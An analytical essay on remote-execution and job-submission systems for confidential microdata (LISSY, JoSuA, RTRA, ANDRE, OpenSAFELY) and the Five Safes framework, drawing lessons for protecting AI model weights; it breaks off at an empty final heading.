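# Remote execution in health and census research as a precedent for protecting AI model weights

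## Remote execution, model weights and the Five Safes

Remote execution, which engineers also call code-to-data, lets people compute on material they are not allowed to hold. The analyst sends code to the place where the owner keeps the material, the code runs there, and only the results come back. Statistical offices and health bodies use it for confidential records about people and firms. Companies that train large AI models face a similar problem, because their researchers must run experiments on model weights that would do lasting harm if somebody copied them, since nobody can retrieve a copy.

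The confidential records are microdata, with one row for each person, household or firm. In an AI company, the protected material is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training.

A survey file with 100 coded answers from each of one million people, at one byte an answer, takes up 100 megabytes. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes a weight, takes up 140 gigabytes, which still fits on a memory stick. A checkpoint saved during training is usually larger because it also holds two running averages for every weight, which the training software needs to continue. At four bytes for each of those three numbers, a checkpoint of the same model takes up 840 gigabytes.

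The harm from a leak is not proportional to its size, though. One row of 100 bytes can expose a person's illness or a firm's sales, and an analyst can memorise it. Banning pens and paper does not prevent this, and *Access to business microdata in the UK* (Ritchie, 2005) therefore calls the risk "irreducible". Model weights are easier to protect in this one respect, because a thief needs all or nearly all of them to run the model, and nobody can memorise 140 gigabytes.

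### Three ways to give access

Owners of health data have traditionally given analysts a copy to open on their own machines, with every row visible in whatever detail the owner left in. Some files are open to anyone. The US Census Bureau, for instance, publishes samples of 1% and 5% of the responses to one of its large surveys. Other files require registration and a signed licence, after which the owner has little control over where they go. The owner therefore has to do nearly all the protecting beforehand, by removing or blurring detail. *Trusted Research Environments* (2020), a white paper from HDR UK, Britain's national health data institute, objects to this approach on practical grounds, because the preparation takes time and often leaves researchers with poorer data. An AI company that publishes its weights for download is also handing over a copy, but it usually has no blurred version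 to offer.

Interactive access keeps the file with the owner. The analyst works live on the real records inside a trusted research environment (TRE), a controlled computing environment where approved people can analyse data but not take them out. She may sit in a guarded room or log in from her office. She can usually browse the rows and see the result of one analysis before trying another. Only staff can release her results, after checking them.

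In job submission, the strictest form of remote execution, the analyst never sees the real records. She writes and tests her program using a description of the file and usually some dummy data, made-up records with the same structure. She then sends in the finished code, and the data owner runs it and returns checked results. LISSY, the job system of the Luxembourg Income Study, works this way, as does OpenSAFELY, which runs researchers' code on English health records.

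*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) describes how the US Census Bureau has used a richer kind of made-up data for the same purpose. The Bureau's SIPP Synthetic Beta imitates nine panels of a national income survey, joined to tax and social security records. The synthetic file resembles the real one statistically, not only in its column names, so researchers could get provisional findings from it. They then sent their code to the Bureau, which ran it on the confidential original and reviewed the output about as strictly as output from its secure research centres.

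Job submission makes trial and error slow. A researcher sends a script, finds that the statistical model fits badly, and sends another. The office cannot know which attempt will end up in the published paper, so it has to check them all. A handbook chapter on disclosure control, sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, calls this very time-consuming for an office that takes the checking seriously. *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016) noted that some countries had explored job servers but that the main growth was in remote interactive laboratories. It also argued that the laboratories' convenience helps security, because researchers have less reason to look for ways around a convenient system. Strict controls can therefore create a risk of their own, and an AI company whose staff run dozens of small experiments a day would soon face it.

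### Where the Five Safes came from

Many statistical offices and health bodies use the Five Safes framework to decide whether an access arrangement is good enough, whatever the mode of access. It judges access by projects, people, settings, data and outputs. The framework dates from early 2003, when the board of the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) received a proposal for a "virtual" research centre where academics could analyse confidential survey returns from businesses. According to *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023), the proposal listed four things to control: projects, people, settings and outputs. The centre, named the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, opened in January 2004 with ten academic users. Four years later it had trained around 400 researchers, according to *Secure access to confidential microdata* (Ritchie, 2008).

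Safe projects concerns whether a proposed use of the data is appropriate. In the 2005 version, a project needed a valid statistical aim and had to avoid embarrassing ONS. Later versions put more weight on law, ethics and public benefit. Desai and colleagues list four levels of control, from least to most strict: no restriction, a record of who the user is, a legal and ethical checklist, and scrutiny by expert assessors. They also insist that the owner should judge the project as if everything else were already in order. For example, whether researchers may use a dataset for epidemiology should not depend on the computer room, because the room does not change the ethics of the study.

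Under safe people, the owner asks whether users can and will follow the rules. Before 2002, ONS took researchers on under £1 contracts, so after a breach it could only reclaim the pound or start a criminal prosecution, and neither threat was credible. Later contracts also bound the researcher's university, which made ordinary disciplinary action possible. Training was compulsory, which matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, most breaches by academics are mistakes and most of the rest are shortcuts around inconvenient rules.

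Safe settings covers the place, the equipment, and procedures such as supervision and audit logs. The ONS laboratory used "thin clients", terminals that show a central server's screen while all the processing stays on the server. The terminals held no files to copy, and researchers had no e-mail or internet inside the laboratory.

Safe outputs concerns the results that leave the secure setting. A table of average sales by town and industry reveals a firm's sales if that firm is the only one in its cell. In the ONS laboratory, a member of staff had to clear every result before release.

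The fifth of the Five Safes, safe data, concerns how easily someone could identify a person or firm from the records themselves. ONS at first needed only the other four, because its laboratory existed for data that were identifiable by nature. Desai and colleagues date the addition to 2007 and explain it as a way to extend the scheme to files from which the owner had already removed some or all identifying detail. The laboratory's planners continued to assume that their own data were unsafe.

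For years people called the framework the "VML security model", after the laboratory's initials. The name "Five Safes" came in 2013 from a web search by someone in New Zealand, and the framework's British developers preferred it to their own. The late renaming may be why *The Five Safes Framework* (2025), a UK government summary, places the framework's development in the 2010s, although four of its five parts were in use a decade earlier. The framework has spread well beyond ONS. South Australia wrote it into a data-sharing act in 2016, and Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 set up accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs. OpenSAFELY's designers also drew on it, as they explain in the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023).

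### Scales, and who sets them

Each "safe" in the Five Safes is a scale of control, and an arrangement can be acceptable even when some of the scales are near zero. The owner of an open file on the internet has no control over people or settings, so all the protection has to come from the file's content. A guarded laboratory gives the owner strong control over people, settings and outputs, so the records can stay detailed.

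Bailie and Gong rate how much control the data owner has on each scale under four arrangements. They call the ratings simplified and heuristic.

| Arrangement | Projects | People | Settings | Data | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public file | Very low | Not applicable | Very low | Low | Very high |
| Download by registered users | Low | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Secure physical laboratory | High | High | Very high | Low | High |
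| Synthetic data, with code run on the real data | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

The last row is closest to job submission. Its controls on people and settings are only medium, a step or two below the laboratory's, but the arrangement can still work because the researcher handles made-up records. The check on outputs stays high because results are the only thing she receives from the real file.

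The entry for a public file looks odd. Bailie and Gong give such a file a low rating for data and a very high one for outputs, while Green and Ritchie put very high control under data and none under outputs. Both pairs of ratings mean that the owner anonymises the file thoroughly before publishing it. The two papers disagree only about whether that work belongs under data or outputs, but this is a reason not to compare scores from different assessors.

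Ritchie's *The ‘Five Safes’* sorts the five into two groups. Projects, people and settings are managerial controls, which an owner applies through applications, training, contracts and locked-down computers. Data and outputs are statistical controls, which change or withhold information. Ritchie recommends setting the managerial controls first and using the statistical ones only for the risk that remains, because the data exist to be used and an owner should remove detail only where no better protection is available. Others have argued for different orders, and Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, considered whether the project should stand apart from the other four. Protection of model weights has to rely even more on managerial controls, because a checkpoint is still worth stealing after its numbers have been rounded.

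The same risk can also be addressed through different parts of the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie cite a dispute over job submission, in which one group of statisticians found that regression results from such systems could disclose confidential values and proposed restricting outputs. Ritchie replied that the danger came from the researchers rather than the regressions, and that controls on people might work better. An owner who can choose the users may well prefer such controls, but one who must serve strangers is less able to rely on them.

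### Criticism and replies

The main published criticism of the Five Safes came from Australia, where several governments had adopted the framework and a federal bill was about to build on it. *Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020) first objects to rating safety at all. Security engineers try to state the conditions under which a protection fails, for example by rating a cryptographic key as good until a certain date against an attacker of a certain strength. A Five Safes assessment does not include such conditions, so an organisation can declare its data safe when outsiders could still re-identify the people in it. The framework also gives no preference to strong techniques such as differential privacy, which adds measured random noise to results to limit mathematically what they reveal about any one person.

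Green and Ritchie call part of this criticism a straw man. In their view, Culnane and colleagues took "safe" as an absolute standard, showed that absolute standards are impossible, and so refuted something nobody had proposed. This reply is fair to the papers from 2016 onward, but less so to the early ones. The ONS table of 2005 set the aim that removal of data "is not possible" and that approved outputs carry no disclosure risk, and the 2008 description defined safe data as "inherently non-disclosive", so readers had some reason to take the word literally. The UK Data Service, which runs its own secure laboratory, still describes safe outputs as "screened and approved outputs that are non-disclosive".

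The two sides do disagree about measurement. Green and Ritchie regard the absence of numbers as a strength. They argue that no common unit exists for the worth of a project and the honesty of a user, and that even the best-developed figures, the probabilities of re-identifying a record, rest on guesses about the attacker's motive, time and other sources of information. Bailie and Gong concede that the framework provides no measures and no strict guarantee, and that formal criteria such as differential privacy do better on both counts. But those criteria cover only part of the data and outputs scales, and do not address who gets access and why. That seems right, and it suggests using a formal limit on outputs wherever one is available, as part of a wider qualitative judgement.

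The objection most relevant to model weights is that strength in one safe cannot make up for weakness in another. Supporters had compared the framework to a graphic equaliser, on which one slider goes up as another comes down, but Culnane and colleagues compared it to a house of cards. If an owner doubts a user and relies on a remote desktop to compensate, the user can still record the screen and extract the data with automated tools. The setting therefore protects the data only if the user is trustworthy. Culnane and colleagues argue that untrustworthy people can undermine every other safe.

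Green and Ritchie agree that the safes depend on one another. They write safe use as a function of people given the setting and of the setting given the people, and say the Five Safes "are very definitely not" independent. Yet the 2016 guide, which they call an accurate account, has the heading "Dimensions are independent". The two texts are consistent only if "independent" describes the order of discussion, in which each question is settled separately before the combination is tested. How far a strong control can make up for a weak one is still disputed, and it varies with the mode of access. The examples in *Not fit for Purpose* are rooms and remote desktops, where the user can see the records. Under job submission she can't see the real records, so she can't capture them from a screen. A dishonest user would have to get information out through her code and its results, so misjudging people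 does less harm and a careless output check does more.

Culnane and colleagues also fault the framework for judging risk at a single moment, although new outside datasets can make an old release dangerous. Others have proposed extra safes to fill such gaps. The Australian Computer Society, a professional body, suggested a "safe lifecycle" and a "safe response" to accidents, among others. Green and Ritchie would rather cover these topics within the existing five, since more headings blur the lines between them. They admit that the framework does not guarantee competence. One UK government organisation describes itself as "Five Safes compliant", a phrase Green and Ritchie call meaningless.

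Bailie and Gong add a limitation that the debate had mostly overlooked. A Five Safes assessment is a self-assessment by the body that holds the data, and its five headings don't cover that body's legal standing or public legitimacy, which are assumed. A national statistical office working under statute can often make that assumption, but an AI company deciding how much access its own staff may have to its model checkpoints has much less basis for it.

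## Job submission systems for statistical microdata, from LISSY onward

The oldest job submission service for survey records belongs to the Luxembourg Income Study (LIS), a database of household incomes. The American economist Timothy Smeeding, the American sociologist Lee Rainwater and the Luxembourgish psychologist Gaston Schaber founded LIS in 1983. They collected household surveys from national offices and recoded them so that researchers could compare countries. According to *Luxembourg Income Study* (Gornick, 2014), the collection grew from seven countries at first to more than 30 by 2002.

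Countries supplied much of the data in the Luxembourg Income Study (LIS) on condition that LIS would not redistribute or copy them, as Coder explains in *User Services and Data Management in the Luxembourg Income Study* (2000). LIS therefore let researchers send in programs instead of giving them files. It still tells users that many of its providers do not allow direct access to their records. The collection now holds 1,060 income datasets from 54 countries and 140 wealth datasets from 25, according to LIS's *Our Data*.

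LIS's rules are harder to relax for a favoured user because a country could respond by no longer supplying data. An AI company that protects its own checkpoints has no outside supplier to answer to, so its managers can waive the rules whenever a project runs late.

### One LISSY job, step by step

A researcher first registers for LISSY, the LIS job system. Registration runs by calendar year, and LIS (2025) says renewal takes two minutes. She can then download small dummy data files to debug her program. LIS warns against drawing conclusions from these files.

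A LISSY user writes her program in R, SAS, SPSS or Stata and refers to the data by an alias. For example, lu10h is the household file for Luxembourg in 2010, and lu10p is the corresponding file on persons. She pastes the program into a web page and submits it. LIS says it automatically checks the program before it runs and the listing (the printed results) afterwards. If either check finds something suspicious, LISSY moves the job to a secure area and marks it "set for review" until a staff member has looked at it. Excessively long listings also go to the secure area.

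Most jobs pass, and the results usually come back within a couple of minutes. They appear on the web page, and LISSY also emails them to the user's registered address, which LIS's *Job Submission* describes as a security measure. Listings are plain text, but users can download charts as images if they add some special lines of code.

In Stata, the commands that trigger a review include "list", which prints rows of data; "cd", "dir" and "ls", which could let a user look around the server's folders; and "erase" and "rm", which delete files. In SAS, LIS forbids "print" and two options that affect how the package runs operating-system commands. LIS also forbids frequency tables of continuous variables. A table of marital status groups many people into a few rows, but a table of exact income has nearly as many rows as households, so it effectively prints the income column. A user who tries to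 view individual records can lose access.

*Access Methods for United States Microdata* (Weinberg, Abowd and colleagues, 2007) dates LISSY to 1983 and its e-mail service to 1987, when it ran over EARN and BITNET, two early networks that linked universities. In that paper, e-mail was still the only way to submit a job. LIS later added a web page, which it now recommends, but as late as September 2025 it still explained how to send a job by e-mail. The message had to begin with four lines giving the user's name, password, statistical package and database. A password in the body of an e-mail is weak protection, but results went to the registered address, so someone who stole the password and sent a job by e-mail would not have received them.

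According to Weinberg and colleagues, 213 LIS users sent 36,280 programs between January 2001 and June 2003, an average of about 170 each, or roughly six a month. Smeeding, in *Procuring Microdata Files for the LIS Project Databank*, counted over 400 users in 30 nations in 2001. His higher figure probably includes people who had registered but sent nothing. On a conference poster, Gornick (2013) put the number of data users in the thousands and reported that new users had doubled in 2011–2012. LIS rebuilt the system in November 2025, partly to handle more jobs, and added an icon that shows users when a job is waiting for manual review (LIS, 2025).

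### Successors in Germany, Canada and the United States

Weinberg and colleagues thought that LISSY had served, "consciously or unconsciously", as a model for many other systems. Later systems divided the work between software and staff in different ways. The table compares LISSY with JoSuA at Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), Real Time Remote Access (RTRA) at Statistics Canada, and ANDRE at the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS).

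| System | Automatic steps | What a person reviews | What users cannot do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISSY | Scans programs and listings, runs jobs | Whatever the scans hold back | Print records, tabulate continuous variables | Running |
| JoSuA, internal mode | Runs jobs, censors results by script | Nothing before the user sees the results | Use blocked commands, download results | Running |
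| JoSuA, publication mode | Runs jobs | Every output file | Obtain results that are not fully anonymous | Running |
| RTRA | Scans programs, builds and rounds tables | No routine review described | Go beyond tables and simple statistics | Running |
| ANDRE | Runs jobs, hides small cells | Doubtful output and a random share of jobs | Use certain SAS procedures | Unclear; on offer in 2012 |

**JoSuA.** IAB holds records on German workers, establishments and benefit claimants, some of them going back to 1975 and accurate to the day. Until 2015 researchers e-mailed scripts to IAB, where staff copied them by hand to an isolated network, ran them and fetched the results for checking. The number of jobs reached about 1,800 in 2014, and *A Modern Job Submission Application* (Eberle, Müller and Heining, 2016) describes how the staff struggled to keep up. In April 2015 IAB introduced JoSuA, a web system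 that another German institute had written.

JoSuA also spares IAB's staff from checking every trial run. Eberle and colleagues note that researchers publish only a small part of their output, so JoSuA offers two modes. In internal mode, a script censors forbidden patterns in the results, and the researcher then sees the results as images on a watermarked page that she cannot download. In publication mode, a member of IAB's scientific staff reads the output and releases it as files.

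About 85% of jobs ran in internal mode in 2016, and Dummert (2022) reported the same share six years later. This greatly reduced the time staff spent on manual review, which averaged 16 minutes a job in 2015 and ranged from one minute to three hours. By May 2016 users were submitting about 700 jobs a month. At 16 minutes each, checking them all would have taken about 560 hours a quarter, more than one full-time post. Staff spent 90 hours on review in the first quarter of 2016, down from 120 a year earlier.

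The internal mode is the weak point. Eberle and colleagues concede that such scripts are "never all-encompassing", and they rely on the contract with the researcher's institution to cover the remaining risk. IAB's *Data usage with JoSuA (Job Submission Application)* forbids users to copy out, photograph or print internal results, or to calculate a censored value from the figures around it. Most of these rules depend on the user's honesty, but IAB enforces one technically by removing a project's earlier internal results when the project submits a publication job, so nobody can compare the two versions.

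Users of Statistics Canada's *Real Time Remote Access* (RTRA) run SAS programs on parts of the master files and can obtain only frequencies, means, percentiles, proportions and similar figures. Before RTRA, agency staff ran researchers' programs in batches and read all the output, which took one or two working days.

RTRA protects its tables by changing the numbers slightly. In a worked example from Statistics Canada, each survey respondent represents 120.5 people in the population, so three married men appear as 361.5. The system rounds this to 362, recalculates the totals, and then applies controlled random rounding, which randomly moves each count up or down to a nearby round number while keeping the rows and columns additive. If two tables differ by a single respondent, the user cannot tell whether a difference in the counts comes from that person or from the rounding. RTRA also hides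 the survey weights, since anyone who knew them could work back from 361.5 to three respondents, and it replaces every count of observations in the program log with a row of x's.

NCHS started ANDRE (Analytical Data Research by Email) in April 1998 and charged $500 a month. By 2007 it had handled 10,000 programs from 45 users over five years. NCHS's 2008 page *Remote access* set out the rules at that time. The system hid any table cell with fewer than five observations, and sometimes other cells that would reveal the hidden value. For example, if a row totals 20 and its visible cells add up to 17, the hidden cell must be 3, so a second cell must be hidden too. Staff also reviewed a random share of jobs, which let NCHS notice failures that its automatic rules had missed.

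NCHS refused two SAS procedures by name: PROC TABULATE, which builds tables, and PROC IML, a matrix language in which users can program their own calculations, including one that returns the data. It still offered remote access by e-mail in 2012. Its manual for researchers, *Preventing Disclosure* (2023), has chapters on secure rooms and on a virtual data service, but it is unclear whether the e-mail system still exists.

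### Lists of forbidden commands and lists of permitted ones

LISSY, JoSuA and ANDRE accept ordinary statistical programs but forbid certain commands, so the operator has to anticipate every dangerous one. A user who cannot type "list" in Stata may find another way to print a row, and the otherwise harmless "mean" command reveals a person's value when run on that person alone. LIS acknowledges this by asking users to avoid any code that could print variables, in any language.

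Statistics Canada's *System limitations* bans more than 50 SAS keywords, including "OBS" and "FIRSTOBS", which select particular rows; "PUT", which writes values to the log; "PEEK", which reads the computer's memory; and "FTP", which transfers files. Many of the banned keywords have legitimate uses. Statistics Canada says it may change the list.

RTRA also lets users create statistics only by calling standard RTRA macros (ready-made pieces of code), so it does not depend on that list alone. According to Statistics Canada, this makes it possible to automate the confidentiality steps. A system that accepts only known requests can apply the right protection to each. DataSHIELD, open-source software for analysing health data held at several sites, works similarly. Each site's server accepts only approved functions and returns summary figures.

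In 2007 the US Census Bureau was testing a prototype called the Microdata Analysis System, in which users chose a population and a statistical model from a menu instead of writing code. The system checked that the population was large enough, fitted the model, and then checked the result. It also replaced the residuals, the gaps between each person's actual value and the model's prediction, with made-up ones, because anyone who has a real residual can add it to the prediction and recover the person's true value.

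Menus and approved functions are safer because they allow less, but a researcher with a new statistical method must wait for the operator to add it. This would seriously limit AI research, where the method itself is often being studied.

Systems also differ in whom they admit. The US National Center for Education Statistics let anyone run tables on its Data Analysis System without a login, because the system produced only tables with some correlations. LISSY allowed "every type of analysis" short of extracting the records, but only for users who had signed a confidentiality pledge. In the terms of the Five Safes, the education agency relied on safe outputs and LIS relied more on safe people.

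### Limits on how much comes out

JoSuA also limits each job to 20 result files, of at most 2 megabytes each and 8 megabytes in total, according to IAB's *JoSuA manual*. IAB's *How to use JoSuA* allows a project nine internal jobs a day and eight publication jobs a month. RTRA allows ten successful submissions a day and a hundred tables.

These limits seem designed mainly to save computing power and staff time, and they do little to protect microdata. Eight publication jobs a month at 8 megabytes each add up to 64 megabytes, enough for the survey answers of 640,000 people at 100 bytes a person. Protection therefore has to come from controlling what the files contain.

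The same limits would be a strong defence for model weights. At 64 megabytes a month, one project would need about 180 years to extract a 140-gigabyte model, even if staff released every file without checking it. The internal mode allows up to 72 megabytes a day, so a thief who captured every screen would need a little over five years. Several projects working together would shorten both times, and part of a model may be worth stealing. Still, a simple cap on volume would protect model weights in a way that it cannot protect statistical microdata.

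The caps on the number of jobs would slow AI researchers too much, but the company could probably drop them and keep the cap on output volume, because many small results carry little information about the weights.

### Operators add interactive access

Several operators familiar with job submission have also adopted live access. *Remote Access Systems for Statistical Analysis of Microdata*, a 2003 discussion paper from Statistics Netherlands, used LISSY to illustrate the properties a remote access system should have. In 2006 the office started OnSite@Home, in which users log in with biometric identification, a smart card and a password and work through a remote desktop. IAB was planning a remote desktop in 2022 and now offers one. LIS has joined Britain's SafePod Network of secure rooms, according to ADR UK's *Luxembourg Income Study joins the SafePod Network*.

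IAB kept job submission when it added the remote desktop. Researchers who visit its secure rooms or use the desktop can explore the real data, but they still need JoSuA to get their results out. They submit the final program as a job, so IAB's staff have the code as well as the output they review. An AI company could copy this arrangement for staff who need to look at a model's internals while they work.

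### How much the safety record proves

LISSY has run for decades and JoSuA for more than ten years, and the guides that LIS and IAB publish for users contain no account of a breach, though one would not be expected to appear there. If none of the 36,280 programs that LIS received between 2001 and mid-2003 caused a breach, the statistical "rule of three" (three divided by the number of trials, for an event that has not yet happened) would give an upper limit of about one breach in 12,000 programs, at 95% confidence. That would be a good result for a survey archive, but less reassuring for an AI company, which might run 12,000 jobs in a week and for which one complete copy of the weights is a permanent loss.

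The calculation also assumes that LIS would have noticed every breach, which is doubtful. A user can subtract one permitted result from another outside the system, so no log records it. In 2007 Weinberg and colleagues knew of no comprehensive way to prevent users from combining outputs in this way. Of the eight systems for which they had information, only those of NCHS and Statistics Canada used any technique to prevent it. The education agency's system kept no usage logs for confidentiality review and required no login, so staff could hardly have told whether a thousand tables came from one person or many.

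Attackers may also have had little reason to try. LISSY's files contain no names, LIS alters some details before loading them, and anyone who extracted a household's income would still have to find out whose it was. The users are mostly academics, who would risk their access and careers for a record of little use to them. Their good behaviour is weak evidence of how well job submission would withstand a determined attacker, such as a competitor or a foreign intelligence service seeking a model's weights.

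## How a study runs in OpenSAFELY

GP (family doctor) records list a person's diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, often over decades, so they reveal far more than the income surveys in LISSY. OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse such records by job submission on a national scale. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford built the software with the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. NHS England, which runs the English health service, funds it and decides who may use it.

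Two companies, TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), store GP records for practices, and OpenSAFELY runs researchers' code inside those companies' data centres. It leaves the records there because earlier schemes to copy them into a central database and pass them on caused an outcry, and three million people opted out of research.

By the end of 2024 OpenSAFELY covered 58 million patient records, according to the Bennett Institute's *The past, present and future of OpenSAFELY*. Analysts from 32 organisations were running 181 projects and had published 86 peer-reviewed papers. A year later NHS England had approved 200 COVID-19 projects, according to the patient notice *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025).

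### How a project gets approval

In March 2026 two advisory groups considered a University of Nottingham proposal to evaluate Pharmacy First, a scheme in which pharmacists treat some minor illnesses to free up GPs' time. The proposal had to go through an NHS England process that now has two stages, a check on the user and then a check on the project.

A user must have completed an accredited course in handling confidential data, signed a data access agreement, and shown experience with health records and with version control, software that keeps every past version of a program. The project needs ethical approval. Bennett Institute staff check the application for completeness and feasibility. The Advisory Group for Data, a mostly independent panel, and a group representing GPs then comment on it, and NHS England decides whether to approve it.

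NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026), the minutes of the panel's March meeting, shows the kind of problem this review picks up. The panel supported the Nottingham study but noted that the application seemed to presume Pharmacy First was a success, and asked how the researchers would avoid biased results. Members also noted that the findings could affect how money is shared between GPs and pharmacists. At the same meeting, the panel held back a University of Manchester study of pregnancy records, partly because its scope was open-ended.

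Approval can stop a project with a weak purpose, but it can't establish that an approved project's finished code will keep to its purpose. According to minutes from OpenSAFELY (2025), in October 2025 the developers were working on a technical limit that would let each project reach only the datasets it had requested. The limit would depend on precise requests, and the panel complained that the Nottingham form did not list exactly which data the researchers would use. Within the permitted datasets, researchers would still have to be trusted to keep to their subject.

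### Writing the code on dummy data

An approved researcher starts with a code repository on GitHub. She first writes a dataset definition in ehrQL (Electronic Health Records Query Language), which states which patients she wants and what she needs to know about each. She also chooses or compiles codelists, the sets of clinical codes that identify a given diagnosis, drug or type of appointment.

An ehrQL dataset can have only one row per patient. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) illustrates this with prescriptions for atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Patient A received it on 12 January, 19 June and 22 August 2025. In the dataset, those three events become one row with the first date, the last date and a count of 3. Similarly, a study of pharmacies couldn't extract a list of every GP visit, but it might count each patient's visits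 in the four weeks after seeing a pharmacist.

This rule keeps full medical histories out of the analysis file and makes the researcher decide in advance what she needs. The definition also gives reviewers a readable record of how she built each variable. However, analysts used to tables of events have to rethink their methods. The rule reduces patients' exposure but doesn't eliminate it, since few people share both a first and a last prescription date.

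ehrQL can use the definition to generate a dummy dataset with the right columns and random contents. The researcher can specify the distribution of values she expects or supply her own dummy tables. She then writes her analysis in R, Python or Stata and runs the whole sequence on her own computer. Each time she saves a new version to GitHub, OpenSAFELY also tests it automatically on dummy data.

Nobody has to trust the researcher during this stage, because she has no real data to misuse. Anyone can download the tools and try them before applying, and new users get help from an experienced researcher, whom OpenSAFELY calls a co-pilot.

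### Running it in the record suppliers' data centres

Once the code works on dummy data, the researcher selects the steps she wants on the OpenSAFELY jobs site and submits a job request. The site holds any step that depends on another until the earlier one has finished. The code goes to the data centre in a container, a package that includes fixed versions of the software it needs, and runs there without her involvement.

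A Nottingham study of pharmacy consultations between 2017 and 2026, including those under Pharmacy First, reached this stage on 12 June 2026. Its job request, number 26289, started at 12:52 and succeeded. The project that the advisory panel considered in March had a different title, so the two may be separate projects.

For a study that uses both companies' records, OpenSAFELY translates the same ehrQL for each database and runs the code in both data centres. The researcher combines the two sets of results herself. In January 2026, research access to Optum's records was closed pending a funding agreement between Optum and NHS England, so studies then could use only TPP's share of the 58 million.

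OpenSAFELY divides the material into four levels, which the Bennett Institute describes as follows.

| Level | Material | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full GP records | Developers at TPP and Optum |
| 2 | Pseudonymised copy, updated weekly | A few OpenSAFELY engineers |
| 3 | Datasets that researchers' code has extracted, still one row per patient | A few OpenSAFELY staff, to check data quality |
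| 4 | Aggregated results | Researchers on the project |

Pseudonymised records lack direct identifiers such as names and addresses. OpenSAFELY's guide warns that removing these does little for privacy, because someone misusing the records could find a celebrity's entire history by searching for facts already in the press. The platform therefore treats Level 2 as if it still identified people.

A researcher's code works on Level 3, but she sees only Level 4. OpenSAFELY still has to trust the people with access to the first three levels, although there are far fewer of them than researchers. If an AI company moved its researchers to job submission, the engineers who run its storage and computers would still have similar access, and the company would need other controls for them.

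### When the code fails on real data

A successful test on dummy data shows only that the program runs on that data. The columns may not relate to each other as they do in real records, so a dummy dataset may include a pregnant 90-year-old. Real records also contain errors that nobody thought to include in the dummy data, such as duplicate entries or impossible dates. A statistical model that fitted the dummy data may fail because one real group had no hospital admissions, and a program that handled a few thousand dummy patients may run out of memory on twenty million real ones.

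Errors that do not stop the program are worse. If a codelist omits a code that many practices use for a pharmacy referral, dummy data generated from that codelist will omit it too. The program will run on the real records without an error message but undercount the referrals. The researcher can catch this only by noticing that a result looks wrong or by comparing it with an outside figure.

When a job fails, the researcher cannot open the row that caused the failure. OpenSAFELY's *Analysis workflow* advises users to have their scripts write log files for debugging, and she reads these inside the secure area. She might add a line that counts patients with no recorded age, correct the code on her own computer, test it again on dummy data and submit a new request. If she suspects the problem is in the extract, she has to rely on the few staff who can see Level 3.

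Logs can also leak data, because an error message may include the value that caused it. Statistics Canada therefore blanks out counts in its logs. In OpenSAFELY, logs must pass the output check before release.

The whole cycle can be quick. On 12 June 2026, a job request from the University of Manchester's project on identifying pregnancies started at 15:24 and failed, and another from the same project started at 17:49 and succeeded. Most projects repeat the cycle many times. In the first 50 projects to have a co-pilot, between July 2021 and April 2023, users made over 10,000 job requests containing over 50,000 jobs, or about 200 requests per project. They released over 5,000 files, about one for every two requests.

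The Bennett Institute argues that working on dummy data discourages researchers from changing their analysis halfway through, which can bias the findings. Two hundred requests still give researchers many chances to do so, even if many of the requests only fixed bugs or reran old code. The public record of each version may restrain researchers more than the dummy data do.

### Seeing the results and getting them out

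Researchers view their results in a program called Airlock. They reach it through a web browser on a remote desktop inside the secure server (Bennett Institute, *Introducing Airlock*, 2025). In Airlock they can open tables and graphs from every job they have run, and they often go back and change the code.

These results are not yet safe to publish, and the researcher sees them before any checker does. Airlock automatically restricts very large files and certain file types, which stops anyone moving a whole patient dataset into the viewing area, but a size limit won't stop a small table that describes one patient. JoSuA's internal mode first censors such results with a script, whereas OpenSAFELY depends more on its users' training and the agreement they signed.

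Before taking any results out of the secure area, the researcher checks that they don't disclose information about patients. She then selects the files and fills in a form explaining what each one shows and what she has done to protect patients. At least two trained checkers must approve every file before it leaves, and they also consider whether it fits the approved project. Like the researcher, the checkers can't see the underlying records. Many results never leave the secure area because the researcher needed them only to decide what to do next.

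### The public log and open code

Anyone can read the list of job requests on OpenSAFELY's jobs site. Each entry gives the researcher's name, organisation and project, the start time and whether the job succeeded, with links to further details. In 2023 OpenSAFELY added separate pages for users, projects and organisations, alongside a log of all requests ever run (*User, project, and organisation Event Logs added*, 2023). A visitor can still see, for example, that code for a London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine study of rheumatoid arthritis care went to TPP's data centre at 11:11 on 25 July 2022. Request numbers had reached 26,291 by 12 June 2026, although some requests had nothing to run.

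Researchers must put their code on GitHub before they can run it on real records. They may keep it private while they work, but they must publish it when they share their results or, if they never finish, within 12 months of running it. The log entry for a run is public immediately, even if the code is still private.

Open code is a safeguard because a researcher who wants to look up her neighbour would have to write a program, submit it under her own name and leave it where anyone can read it. She can't delete the log entry or claim that she ran something else. Someone who browses records on a remote desktop leaves, at best, a trail of clicks that only the operator can examine. Publishing the code also helps honest researchers, who can check and reuse each other's definitions.

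These measures deter people who care about their careers. They are weaker against someone who expects to have left before the code is published, and they work only if people read the code. NHS England told a public panel in April 2026 that the open repository allows people to identify inappropriate activity, but the minutes give no example of an outsider doing so.

The first version of a researcher's code cannot disclose anything about patients, because she writes it using only dummy data. Once she has seen unreleased results in Airlock, she could copy a figure from them into a later version, and code does not go through the output check. OpenSAFELY's guide claims that all its users' code is certain not to disclose anything about patients, because they write it using only dummy data, but this also depends on their training and honesty.

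An AI company would probably not publish its research code, but it could keep the same kind of log internally, with every job tied to a named person and an exact version of the code, and open it to all its researchers or to an outside auditor. Fewer people could read the log, but they would understand the code better than most members of the public.

### The legal basis in late 2026

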